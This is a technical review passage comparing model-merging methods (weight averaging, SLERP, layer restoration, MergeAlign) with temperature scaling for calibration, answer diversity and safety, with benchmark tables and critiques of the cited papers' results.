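Hu and colleagues mixed each chat model with its base model at shares from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B with ordinary weight averaging. IFEval is the instruction-following test described earlier, and the MATH column covers only the hardest level of that dataset.

| α | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
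| 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.04 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.08 | 24.6% | 33.2% |
| 0.2 | 50.8% | 0.12 | 30.5% | 37.4% |
| 0.3 | 51.4% | 0.16 | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 0.4 | 51.6% | 0.19 | 49.9% | 48.3% |
| 0.5 | 51.6% | 0.22 | 51.8% | 52.5% |
| 0.6 | 51.2% | 0.26 | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| 0.7 | 50.8% | 0.29 | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 50.5% | 0.31 | 77.6% | 62.1% |
| 0.9 | 49.7% | 0.34 | 78.4% | 61.9% |
| 1 (chat) | 47.8% | 0.48 | 80.6% | 63.1% |

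On MMLU-Pro, every mixture was more accurate than both the base model and the chat model, and better calibrated than the chat model. With spherical averaging, the paper's main method, the best mixtures beat the chat model by 4.4 points at 12 billion weights and 4.1 at 27 billion, and the base model by 1.9 and 2.5 points.

The best share for the chat model on MMLU-Pro was 0.4 at 12 billion parameters and 0.5 at 27 billion. An even split of Gemma-3-27B scored nearly four points higher than the chat model on MMLU-Pro, but 29 points lower on IFEval and 11 lower on MATH. Hu and colleagues conclude that 0.5 is a good default across benchmarks, but these results don't support that for a chat model. Most people want a chat model to follow instructions, so 0.8 looks like a much better compromise for this model. It gained 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, cut the calibration error by a third, and lost 3 points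 on IFEval and 1 on MATH.

The larger Gemma models gained more on MMLU-Pro than the small ones. At four billion weights, the gain over the chat model was under a point. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging works better in larger models. In the Qwen family, however, the gain was 1.3 points at 1.5 billion weights, 5.1 at three billion and 2.8 at seven billion, and the best shares were between 0.7 and 0.9. Two Gemma models are weak evidence for a trend. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best share was 0.2 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-27B, but the curves are nearly flat, so noise could easily move the peak.

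### Does the merging method matter?

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) treats the two sets of weights as directions and moves along the arc between them instead of the straight line. With Ω for the angle between them, the result is

$$\theta_\alpha=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_0+\frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1$$

If the angle between the parents' weights is 10 degrees, an even split with SLERP multiplies each parent by 0.502, compared with 0.5 in ordinary averaging. A model usually stays close to its starting weights during post-training, so the two methods should give nearly the same result. At α = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B scored 44.07% on MMLU-Pro with SLERP and 44.04% with ordinary averaging.

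Hu and colleagues also tried DARE-TIES. It uses DARE to discard a random part of the weight changes and scale up the rest to compensate, and the TIES rule described earlier to handle changes that conflict. It scored 43.26% at the same share, and its best mixture still beat both parent models. None of the three methods is clearly better, which is a good reason to use the simplest.

Extrapolating beyond the chat model did not work. At α = 1.1, Gemma-3-12B lost about 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, and at α = 2 its IFEval score fell from 77% to 10%. The two RL-trained models in the previous section tolerated mild extrapolation much better, perhaps because both had been through the same fine-tuning.

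### A suspicious jump next to the chat model

A smooth path between two models should give scores that change gradually. Several of Hu and colleagues' curves instead jump between α = 0.9 and the chat model itself:

| Measure | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro ECE | 0.395 | 0.430 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 58.0% | 56.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH level 5 | 35.5% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
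| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 32.5% | 39.2% | 73.0% |

Llama's instruction-following score nearly halves when the base model gets a tenth of the weight. The averaging itself may cause this drop, but a difference in the test set-up would explain it at least as well. Merging software has to take the prompt format and the end-of-answer token from one of the parent models. If the mixtures ran with the base model's settings and the chat model with its own, the scores would drop like this. Hu and colleagues don't discuss the drop, so this explanation is a guess from the numbers.

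If it is right, the mixtures may follow instructions better than the table suggests, and part of the improvement in calibration may not come from averaging. The accuracy gains over the chat model would also be smaller. For Gemma-3-27B on MMLU-Pro, about two of the four points appear between the chat model and α = 0.9. The gains over the base model are less in doubt, because accuracy rises gradually as α increases from 0. Merging at α = 1 and comparing the result with the downloaded chat model would settle the question in a few minutes.

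### Varied answers and simulated opinions

Hu and colleagues also tested mixtures of the Gemma-3-12B chat and base models on a subset of NoveltyBench, the test of distinct answers described earlier. The chat model gave few distinct answers, while the base model gave many but less useful ones. The mixtures did better than a straight-line trade-off between the two, and some combined high usefulness with considerable variety.

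SimBench tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers, using 20 datasets from the social and behavioural sciences. A model that always predicts only the most popular answer scores badly. The best mixture scored 20.4, the chat model 18.2 and the base model 7.7. The mixture's small lead over the chat model is less reliable than it looks because the best of several mixtures was compared with a single model.

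### Restoring a block of layers

Selective Layer Restoration, mentioned in the first section, resets a block of consecutive layers to their pre-trained weights. Zhang and colleagues needed a quick way to find the right block, because judging stories or poems for several hundred candidates would take too long.

They devised a test called Constrained Random Character. It has 20 prompts that ask for a random digit in some range and 20 that ask for a random letter. The valid answers are known and each is a single token, so one can read their probabilities from the model without sampling. Quality is the total probability of the valid answers, and diversity is the entropy of the probabilities among those answers.

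Suppose the prompt asks for a digit from 0 to 5. A model that gives 3 a probability of 90% and each of the other five digits 2% has perfect quality, but its entropy is only 0.49. An even spread over the six digits would have an entropy of 1.79.

Zhang and colleagues scored every possible block, kept those with at least 90% of the chat model's quality, and chose the one with the highest diversity. The search took between 30 minutes and an hour on one GPU. With layers numbered from 0, the chosen blocks were layers 12–17 for Llama-3.1-8B, 12–27 for Qwen2.5-7B and 17–27 for Gemma-2-9B.

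The layer range printed for Qwen, 12–27, can't be right. The model has 28 layers, so these are its last 16. Zhang and colleagues also tested a control that restored the same number of layers as the chosen block, but took them from the end of the model. For Qwen, the two would be the same model, yet the chosen block gave correct answers 97.8% of the time on a set of open-ended questions and the control only 69.5%. Anyone using Qwen would need to rerun the search.

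They compared restoration with plain averaging on poems, stories and jokes, with 32 samples per prompt. They measured diversity with text embeddings and used another language model to judge quality. On average across three models and the three kinds of writing, restoration raised diversity by 42.5% and lowered quality by 2.1%, while plain averaging raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%.

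Recomputing these means from the paper's full results gives the same figures for restoration but 24% and 7% for averaging. The results also contain what look like copying errors, such as identical diversity scores for Qwen's poems and stories. These problems don't change the ranking of the two methods, but they make the exact margin uncertain. More than half of averaging's diversity gain comes from Qwen's jokes alone.

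The averaging baseline is easy to copy incorrectly. The printed formula multiplies the base model by α, which is 0.85 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma, so the Llama and Gemma mixtures would be 85% and 90% base model. In the convention used here, the chat shares would be 0.15 for Llama, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.10 for Gemma.

The formula appears to be reversed, so that the chat shares were 0.85, 0.50 and 0.90. The Llama and Gemma mixtures wrote almost as well as the chat models, while the evenly mixed Qwen lost 20% of its quality on poems. If Llama and Gemma had been nearly all base model, they would probably have lost more quality than Qwen.

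The effect is easiest to see on questions with many right answers. Llama's chat version answered Yellowstone in all eight printed samples when asked to name a US national park, while the restored version named eight different parks. Across 40 such questions with 128 samples each, the restored Llama gave 46% of the listed correct answers, compared with 20% for the chat model and 29% for the average. The share of its answers that were correct fell only from 98.6% to 96.8%.

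Restoring the earliest layers instead changed almost nothing, and restoring the latest ones made more of the answers wrong. Lin and colleagues got their best results with the early layers. The two findings are compatible because they wanted to recover general language skills and did not measure variety.

On GSM8K the gains look enormous:

| Model | Pass@1, chat | Pass@1, averaged | Pass@1, restored | Pass@64, chat | Pass@64, averaged | Pass@64, restored |
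|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.5% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen | 7.4% | 28.0% | 32.2% | 72.6% | 76.8% | 90.5% |
| Gemma | 1.1% | 8.3% | 21.2% | 26.3% | 44.2% | 84.2% |

But the test used only questions that the chat model had got wrong with greedy decoding, 100 for each model. Almost any model that makes different mistakes will look better than the chat model on such a set, even if it is no better overall. The comparison between restoration and averaging is fairer, since neither was used to choose the questions. Restoration did better than averaging for all three models. They all had seven to nine billion weights, so nobody knows whether the advantage holds for larger models.

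### A specialised base model

A hospital or law firm that trains a base model further on its own documents may find that the resulting model no longer follows instructions. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had this problem with GatorTronLlama, which is Llama-3.1-8B with further pre-training on clinical notes and medical literature. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, they averaged it with Meta's ordinary chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

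| Model | Medical knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 69.0% | 22.4% |
| SLERP, α = 0.4 | 70.4% | – |
| SLERP, α = 0.7 | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.5% | 52.5% |

The mixture with α = 0.7 follows instructions almost as well as the chat model and scores slightly higher on medical knowledge than either parent model. The clinical model led the chat model by only half a point on medical knowledge, so the mixture's main gain is over the clinical model, in instruction following.

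Hu and colleagues reported 73% on IFEval for the same chat model. The two studies score the test a little differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. The prompt format may have differed here too. Lyu and colleagues found no sudden drop just below α = 1, which gives more reason to doubt the drop Hu and colleagues reported.

They then fine-tuned the models on five tasks, such as summarising radiology reports and listing a patient's active problems. The SLERP mixture did best on all five. It also needed less data, scoring about the same on radiology summaries with 64 examples as the clinical model did with 256. The ordinary average did less well, and on two tasks it scored below the unmixed clinical model. The SLERP mixture used α = 0.4 and the ordinary one α = 0.5, so the difference between them may come from the mixing share or from chance rather than the averaging method.

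Merging took 40 minutes for nine mixtures, while instruction tuning the clinical model on 409,593 examples took over 18 hours on the same hardware. The scores measure only overlap with reference texts, and no clinician checked the summaries for errors, a check that would be essential before anyone used such a model for patients.

### What happens to safety

Post-training also teaches a model to avoid toxic statements and refuse harmful requests, which the base model never learned. Hu and colleagues tested base-chat mixtures of Gemma-3-12B and of Qwen2.5-7B on two benchmarks. ToxiGen measures toxicity, and higher scores are safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, and lower scores are safer.

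| α | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Giving the base model a 10% weight in the average lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points and Qwen's by 25. The drop may again be partly an artefact of the prompt format, but this needs testing. Hazardous knowledge changed little, though in most cases the mixtures scored slightly higher than both parent models, as expected if averaging improves a model's performance on knowledge questions in general.

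Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, and that the mixtures create no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. But every Qwen mixture scored one to two and a half points below the base model on ToxiGen. The argument also covers only deliberate misuse. If a company replaces its chat model with a mixture, its customers will expect the chat model's behaviour, so for them the mixture should be compared with the chat model. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

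### Adding safety to a specialised model

Merging can also work in the other direction and give a specialised model the refusals it lacks. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, call their method MergeAlign. It takes the change that specialised training made to the base model and the change that alignment made, and adds both to the base model:

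$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+(\theta_{\text{expert}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

MergeAlign adds the expert's and the chat model's changes to the base model at full size, whereas an even average of the two models halves each change. For example, if a weight is 0.20 in the base model, 0.60 in the expert and 0.10 in the chat model, MergeAlign gives 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.50, while the average gives 0.35.

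Thakkar and colleagues used medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B together with Meta's chat version. They measured safety as the share of responses that a classifier judged safe on two sets of provocative prompts, BeaverTails and a set of red-team prompts that people wrote to elicit harmful answers. The table shows the medical results.

| Model | Medical tests | Safe, red-team prompts | Safe, BeaverTails |
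|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6% | 22.6% | 70.9% |
| Medical expert | 61.4% | 29.7% | 67.8% |
| Chat model | 58.1% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Expert and chat, SLERP | 62.2% | 92.3% | 95.5% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 98.3% | 99.7% |

MergeAlign was as safe as the chat model and almost as good at medicine as the expert. Results were similar for the financial model, whose score on the red-team prompts rose from 53.0% to 97.9%. Training the medical expert directly for safety, using LoRA and the preference-tuning method ORPO, gave a safety score of only 45.8% and lowered the medical score to 59.8%.

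The SLERP row is a real average, but the two models' shares varied by layer, with the chat model supplying the first and last layers and the expert supplying the middle ones. When the shares were the same in every layer, the medical mixture was safe on 88.5% of prompts with a chat model share of 0.7, and on 79.4% with a share of 0.3. Averaging can restore many refusals even when the aligned model has a minority share, but it does not restore them all.

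Thakkar and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen models specialised in code and in mathematics. The code model became safer and kept nearly all its coding skill, but the mathematics model became less safe and worse at mathematics. The method also requires a chat model built from the same base model as the specialised model.

Every refusal counts as a success in the safety scores, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. Thakkar and colleagues did not test how often the merged model refuses harmless questions. In one example from the paper, the question is "how do I make a walkway slippery?" The medical expert gave instructions, while the merged model sensibly answered that doing so is not recommended because people could fall.

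### Tests to repeat before use

A merged model is a new model, and the safety and quality results that the developer published for the chat model don't carry over to it. These tests cover the losses described above:

1. Start with the α = 1 check described earlier. If the result doesn't match the chat model, every other result is unreliable.
2. Score instruction following and difficult multi-step problems as well as knowledge questions. Starting at α = 0.9 and moving down in small steps makes it easy to see where the first of these scores drops.
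3. Send the model harmful requests in the same prompt format, and with the same system prompt, that users will get. Several samples per request are necessary, because a more varied model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth.
4. Send it harmless requests that sound dangerous, and count needless refusals. This matters most after a MergeAlign-style merge.
5. Measure toxicity in ordinary conversation, and calibration on questions from the actual application.

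The chat model should go through the same tests as the averaged model, on the same day and with the same software. Its published scores come from a different set-up, which can change results substantially, as the two IFEval scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (73% and 53%) show.

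## Temperature scaling compared with weight averaging

Averaging weights produces a new model that needs testing from scratch. Raising the temperature changes only one setting, and it can also make a model less confident and its answers more varied. If it restored the lost diversity as well as averaging does, there would be little reason to average weights.

People use temperature for two purposes, and averaging compares with it differently in each. One is to correct a model's confidence, with T fitted to labelled data. The other is to get more varied samples from a language model, with T usually set by hand. (T can also go into the training loss, which the next section covers.) Both use the same formula. If $p_i$ is the probability of option i at T = 1, then

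$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising every probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing gives exactly the same result as dividing the raw scores by T before the softmax, so someone who has only the probabilities can still apply temperature scaling. The order of the candidates for the next token never changes, because every probability is raised to the same power.

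### Correcting confidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, choose the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy on n held-out examples with known labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p^{(T)}_{y_i}$$

Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its answer a probability of 90% but is right only 75% of the time. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Setting the temperature T to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%.

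They tested this on ordinary image and text classifiers. The table shows the expected calibration error before and after fitting T.

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | ResNet 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Bird species | ResNet 50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet 161 | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| 20 News (news articles by topic) | DAN 3 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
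| Reuters (news articles by topic) | DAN 3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Temperature scaling failed only on Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated. Multiplying the scores by a full matrix of fitted numbers, a more flexible correction, raised the calibration error on the bird photographs to 21.13% because the matrix had far too many parameters for a small held-out set.

A single temperature may be enough because overconfidence can grow even while the network gets better at choosing the right class. When Guo and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 network, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the test data was rising. Temperature scaling corrects the network's confidence without changing which class it chooses.

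The fit is quick and has a single best value as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the model gets all of them right, the fit pushes T towards 0 and makes the model even more confident. Using a larger held-out set or keeping T at 1 or above usually solves this.

A fitted temperature can't improve the accuracy of the model's top answer, as Hu and colleagues note when they contrast it with merging. It also can't correct in advance for a distribution shift, since Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same source. If the two-option classifier is right only 55% of the time on unfamiliar inputs, it will still give its answers a probability of 75%. Lin and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence on ImageNet-A, and fitting a temperature on ordinary ImageNet photographs would not have revealed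 it.

### Raising the temperature for varied answers

Mattei and Loureiro show that a higher temperature makes the distribution over a single token more even by almost any reasonable measure, not only entropy. But a language model samples hundreds of tokens in a row, and the added randomness accumulates.

Suppose that at each of 200 steps the model gives 99.9% to an acceptable token and 0.1% to one that would ruin the solution. At T = 1, the model avoids the bad token at all 200 steps 82% of the time. At T = 1.5, the odds at each step drop from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1, and it succeeds only 14% of the time. If ten bad tokens share the 0.1% equally, it succeeds about 1% of the time, because raising the temperature increases the total probability of many unlikely tokens more than that of a single one. Real solutions fail less often than this because a model can recover from an odd word, but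 the risk is why most sampling software discards the least likely tokens before sampling.

Applying T to each token also differs from applying it to whole answers. Raising T on whole answers would always make them more varied, but it would require a sum over every possible text. Raising T on each token doesn't guarantee more variety. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens, each of them 0 or 1. The first is 1 with a probability of 51%. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin flip, and after a 0 it is 99% certain. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first token's probabilities more even, so the model starts with 0 more often, and the entropy of the pair drops from 1.55 to 1.52 bits. Above 0.5 the entropy rises again. The effect is small and occurs at temperatures lower than anyone would use to get variety, and they leave open whether it matters in real models.

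Raising the temperature can add the wrong kind of variety. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) raised the temperature of an OLMo model to about 1.9, where its continuations had as much entropy as the training text. But less of the generated text fell within the estimated range of real continuations, and a separate language model gave it a lower probability than the training text.

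Sampling also can't bring back an answer to which the model now assigns almost no probability. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) examined models whose predicted answers had become too uniform after fine-tuning on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Raising the temperature from T = 0 to T = 1 changed 7.1% of the predictions of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its score for the spread of answers only rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Temperatures above T = 1 weren't tested and might have had a larger effect.

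### Averaging with a model that knows nothing

Temperature and weight averaging are closely related, which is easiest to see in a model whose scores are linear in its weights. If all the weights are 0, every option scores 0 and all options are equally likely. This blank model knows nothing about the task. Averaging it with a fine-tuned model at mixing share α multiplies every fine-tuned weight by α, and therefore every score:

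$$z_i^{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha z_i=\frac{z_i}{1/\alpha}$$

Mixing a model's logits with all-zero logits, with a share α on the model, is temperature scaling with T = 1/α. A share of 0.5 corresponds to T = 2, and a share of 0.8 to T = 1.25. WiSE-FT applies the same linear interpolation to weights, but it mixes the fine-tuned model with the trained zero-shot model instead of with zeros.

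Dividing all the weights by T is exactly equivalent to using temperature T only for linear models. In a network of two linear layers, halving every weight cuts the output to a quarter, which corresponds to T = 4 instead of 2. In a modern language model, shrinking all the weights generally doesn't correspond to any single temperature.

Mattei and Loureiro discuss an older theorem showing that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. So temperature is a sensible choice when we know only that a distribution is too narrow. An early checkpoint adds information about which of the neglected answers should get more probability. Using it can also change which answer ranks first, whereas temperature is the only linear correction to the scores that never does.

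### A worked comparison

In this example, two problems each have three possible answers, with the correct answer listed first. The late checkpoint gives the answers probabilities of (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) on problem 1 and (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on problem 2, so it is confidently wrong on the first and confidently right on the second. The early checkpoint gives (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) on both.

For a linear model, averaging the weights at α = 0.5 gives the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. On problem 1, the square roots of 0.25 × 0.50, 0.70 × 0.20 and 0.05 × 0.30 are 0.354, 0.374 and 0.122, which rescale to 0.42, 0.44 and 0.14. At the matching temperature, T = 2, the late model alone gives 0.32, 0.54 and 0.14, which are the rescaled square roots of its own probabilities.

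| Model | Problem 1, Pass@1 | Problem 2, Pass@1 | Mean Pass@1 | Mean Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, T = 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.575 | 0.842 |
| Early, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| Late, T = 2 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.506 | 0.889 |
| Average, T = 1 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.591 | 0.940 |

Temperature scaling and weight averaging both help on problem 1 and hurt on problem 2, but averaging helps more on the first and hurts less on the second. Averaging in the early checkpoint moves probability towards the correct answer specifically, while raising the temperature moves it towards all the unlikely answers.

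The Pass@k bound depends on the mean error and the variance across problems, which are 0.425 and 0.106 for the late model. Setting T = 2 cuts the variance to 0.034 but raises the mean error to 0.494. Averaging reduces both, the variance to 0.031 and the mean error to 0.409.

Without any tuning, the weight-averaged model beats the late model at every temperature, not just T = 2, on both mean Pass@1 and mean Pass@4. The late model's mean Pass@1 peaks at about 0.58, with T slightly below 1, and its mean Pass@4 at about 0.89, with T slightly above 2.

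### When the early model is wrong too

The example depends on the early checkpoint being right about problem 1. Suppose its probabilities there are (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) instead, so that it gives the highest probability to the same wrong answer as the late checkpoint. Averaging then lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.17, while T = 2 still raises it to 0.32. Over the two problems, the averaged model has a mean Pass@1 of 0.469 and Pass@4 of 0.762, worse than the late model at either temperature.

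There is a simple rule for this. Compare the correct answer with one wrong rival, and write $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the rival's in the early and late models. The ratios after each remedy are

$$\text{average: } r_0^{\,1-\alpha}\,r_1^{\,\alpha}\qquad\qquad T=1/\alpha:\; r_1^{\,\alpha}$$

So against that rival, averaging does better than the matching temperature whenever the early model prefers the correct answer ($r_0 > 1$), and better than the late model alone whenever $r_0 > r_1$. In the first version of problem 1, $r_0$ was 2.5 against the main rival and $r_1$ was 0.36. In the second version, $r_0$ was 0.17.

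Averaging can work even when the early checkpoint isn't more accurate overall, which is usually the case, but the checkpoint has to be better on the problems that the late model gets wrong. The per-problem Pass@1 estimates from the section on measuring diversity are enough to check this before merging.

### Decoding tests on a real model

Dang and colleagues made the same comparison with Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K. They sampled at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 from each SFT checkpoint and from its equal-weight average with the first-epoch checkpoint. Higher temperatures improved Pass@k for the unaveraged checkpoints, but no unaveraged checkpoint at any of these temperatures reached the Pass@k of the average made from the final checkpoint.

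They also plotted the per-problem errors of the final checkpoint at T = 1.5. The peaks near 0 and 1 flattened, so the variance across problems fell, but the mean error rose. Weight averaging reduced both. The worked example shows the same pattern, although accumulated randomness also hurts the real model because it writes out a full solution. They measured sample diversity directly and found that it rose with temperature, as did the chance of an outlier answer.

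Min-p sampling tries to keep variety while removing outliers by dropping any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a top token at 60%, it drops every token below 6%. Dang and colleagues tried fractions from 0 to 0.3 at temperatures from 1 to 1.6. At T = 1.6, no fraction matched the Pass@1 of the best fraction at T = 1. They suspect that every decoding method that adds diversity also lowers Pass@1, though they don't prove it.

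In a separate test, they tuned several sampling rules, trying temperatures from 0.8 to 1.8 for each. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, and top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of top tokens. The table gives the best score each rule reached at any SFT checkpoint.

| Measure | Plain sampling | Top-k | Nucleus | Min-p | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
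| Pass@2 | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Pass@4 | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 83.2% |
| Pass@8 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 76.0% | 90.1% |

The choice of sampling rule made little difference. The differences were slightly larger at the last checkpoint, where Pass@2 was 55.0% for min-p, 54.7% for plain sampling and 52.8% for nucleus sampling.

The paper is inconsistent about which model the table describes. The main text gives the rounded Pass@2 and Pass@4 scores as results for Gemma, while the appendix gives the full table as results for Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The Qwen label is probably correct, because the appendix's separate Qwen scores for the last checkpoint are slightly lower than those in the table, as expected if the table shows the best scores from the same run.

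### Why the oracle does so much better

The oracle in the last column submits the model's k most frequent distinct final answers. It is not a usable decoder because it requires knowing how often the model would give each answer. In the worked example, the late model's two most frequent answers to problem 1 include the correct one, so the oracle's Pass@2 is 1. Two independent samples have a Pass@2 of only 0.44, because about half the time both are the same wrong answer.

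The 19-point gap at Pass@2 measures how many attempts are wasted on repeated answers. On many of these problems, the fine-tuned model already gave the correct answer a fair amount of probability, but independent sampling kept drawing its most likely answer.

This suggests a simple alternative when samples are easy to generate but hard to check, for example when a person has to review each answer. One can draw 100 samples, group them by final answer and submit only the few most common answers. That should close much of the gap without changing the weights or the temperature. It doesn't help when software checks every sample anyway, or when none of the 100 samples has the correct answer. It also needs answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, so it would be hard to apply to proofs or programs.

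### Stacking layers instead of averaging them

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, join the first i layers of a chat model to the remaining layers of its base model, without averaging any weights. They call this FrankenMerging, a name from earlier work on merging software. In the notation used here, α is 1 in the lower layers and 0 in the upper ones. Selective Layer Restoration, from the previous section, can instead restore a block in the middle and keep the chat model's layers on both sides.

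They expected the upper layers to control variety of content and the lower layers variety of wording, and tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. They sampled ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task. They measured variety of wording by how few word sequences the outputs shared, and variety of content by the distance between the outputs' text embeddings. As i grew, variety of content generally moved from the base model's level towards the chat model's. Reversing the order, with the base model at the bottom, made the wording less varied at most split points.

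Sumita and colleagues compared weight averaging with temperature scaling on Japanese-to-English translation and summarisation, where outputs can be scored automatically against a reference text. They ran both original models at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. Quality stayed fairly stable up to T = 1 and then fell sharply. To compare whole sets of settings, they plotted each setting by diversity and quality and measured the area that the points cover beyond a fixed corner. A larger area means better combinations of the two. The areas below are in thousandths.

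| Diversity of | Model and task | Stacked models | Base model, all T | Chat model, all T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Llama 2, translation | 43.80 | 11.89 | 15.98 |
| Wording | Llama 2, summaries | 25.99 | 2.16 | 9.64 |
| Wording | Qwen 2.5, translation | 5.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wording | Qwen 2.5, summaries | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Content | Llama 2, translation | 17.61 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
| Content | Llama 2, summaries | 10.34 | 2.83 | 3.34 |
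| Content | Qwen 2.5, translation | 11.53 | 11.99 | 0.00 |
| Content | Qwen 2.5, summaries | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Stacking won 14 of the 16 comparisons. In the other two, both for Qwen's variety of content, it tied with the base model at various temperatures.

The zeros for Qwen's chat model need some caution because Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain-text prompts without the chat template, the layout of special tokens that a chat model sees in training. People don't normally run a chat model this way, and Qwen's chat version translated and summarised worse than its base version under these conditions. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether stacking beats a properly prompted chat model at a higher temperature.

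The stacked set also contained 31 points for Llama and 27 for Qwen, compared with 11 temperatures for each original model, and extra points can enlarge the area but not shrink it. The difference in number probably doesn't explain the result for wording, because for at least 30 of the 31 stacked Llama models and at least 21 of the 27 Qwen ones, no temperature setting matched or exceeded the stacked model on both diversity and quality.

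The gain in diversity may also be of limited use on the tasks tested, since few people want ten very different translations of one sentence. For stories and dialogue, where variety matters more, the researchers measured diversity but not quality. They also did not compare stacking with ordinary weight averaging. Because the upper layers come from a model with no safety training, the researchers advise testing safety before use, as with any mixture of a chat model and its base.

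### When temperature is enough

Averaging requires the weights of both models, so it is impossible for a model that is available only through an API, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. It is also impossible for a fine-tuned model whose starting point is unpublished and whose early checkpoints nobody kept. In both cases, users can usually still set the sampling temperature.

Temperature is also the better tool when the model's answers are good and only its confidence is wrong. Fitting one number takes a few hundred labelled examples and leaves the top answers unchanged, and it does not put instruction following or refusals at risk as long as the product keeps its usual sampling settings. The choice is harder when accuracy also matters. The even mixture of Gemma-3-27B and its base model improved both calibration and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but it was much worse at following instructions. Judging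 by Guo and colleagues' results on classifiers, a fitted temperature could probably reduce the calibration error at least as much, but it would not change the chat model's accuracy.

When the goal is varied answers, it makes sense to try a range of temperatures first because this needs no merging. If the fine-tuned model at T = 1.2 matches the early checkpoint's Pass@k at the intended k without losing much Pass@1, temperature scaling is enough. If Pass@k improves only a little before falling as the temperature rises, the model has probably lost something that a higher temperature can't restore.

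### Using both together

Averaging and temperature combine easily, because one changes the model and the other changes how people sample from it. For a linear model, the combined effect is

$$p_i\;\propto\;p_{0,i}^{\,(1-\alpha)/T}\;p_{1,i}^{\,\alpha/T}$$

The mixing share controls how much each parent contributes to the ranking of the answers, and T controls how strongly sampling favours the top ones. Averaging often flattens the distribution, so the best temperature may be lower for the averaged model than for the fine-tuned model. In the first version of the worked example, sampling at T = 0.5 raises the averaged model's mean Pass@1 from 0.591 to 0.700 and its mean Pass@4 from 0.940 to 0.953. The same temperature lowers the late model's mean Pass@1 from 0.575 to 0.552 because it makes the wrong answer to problem 1 even more likely.

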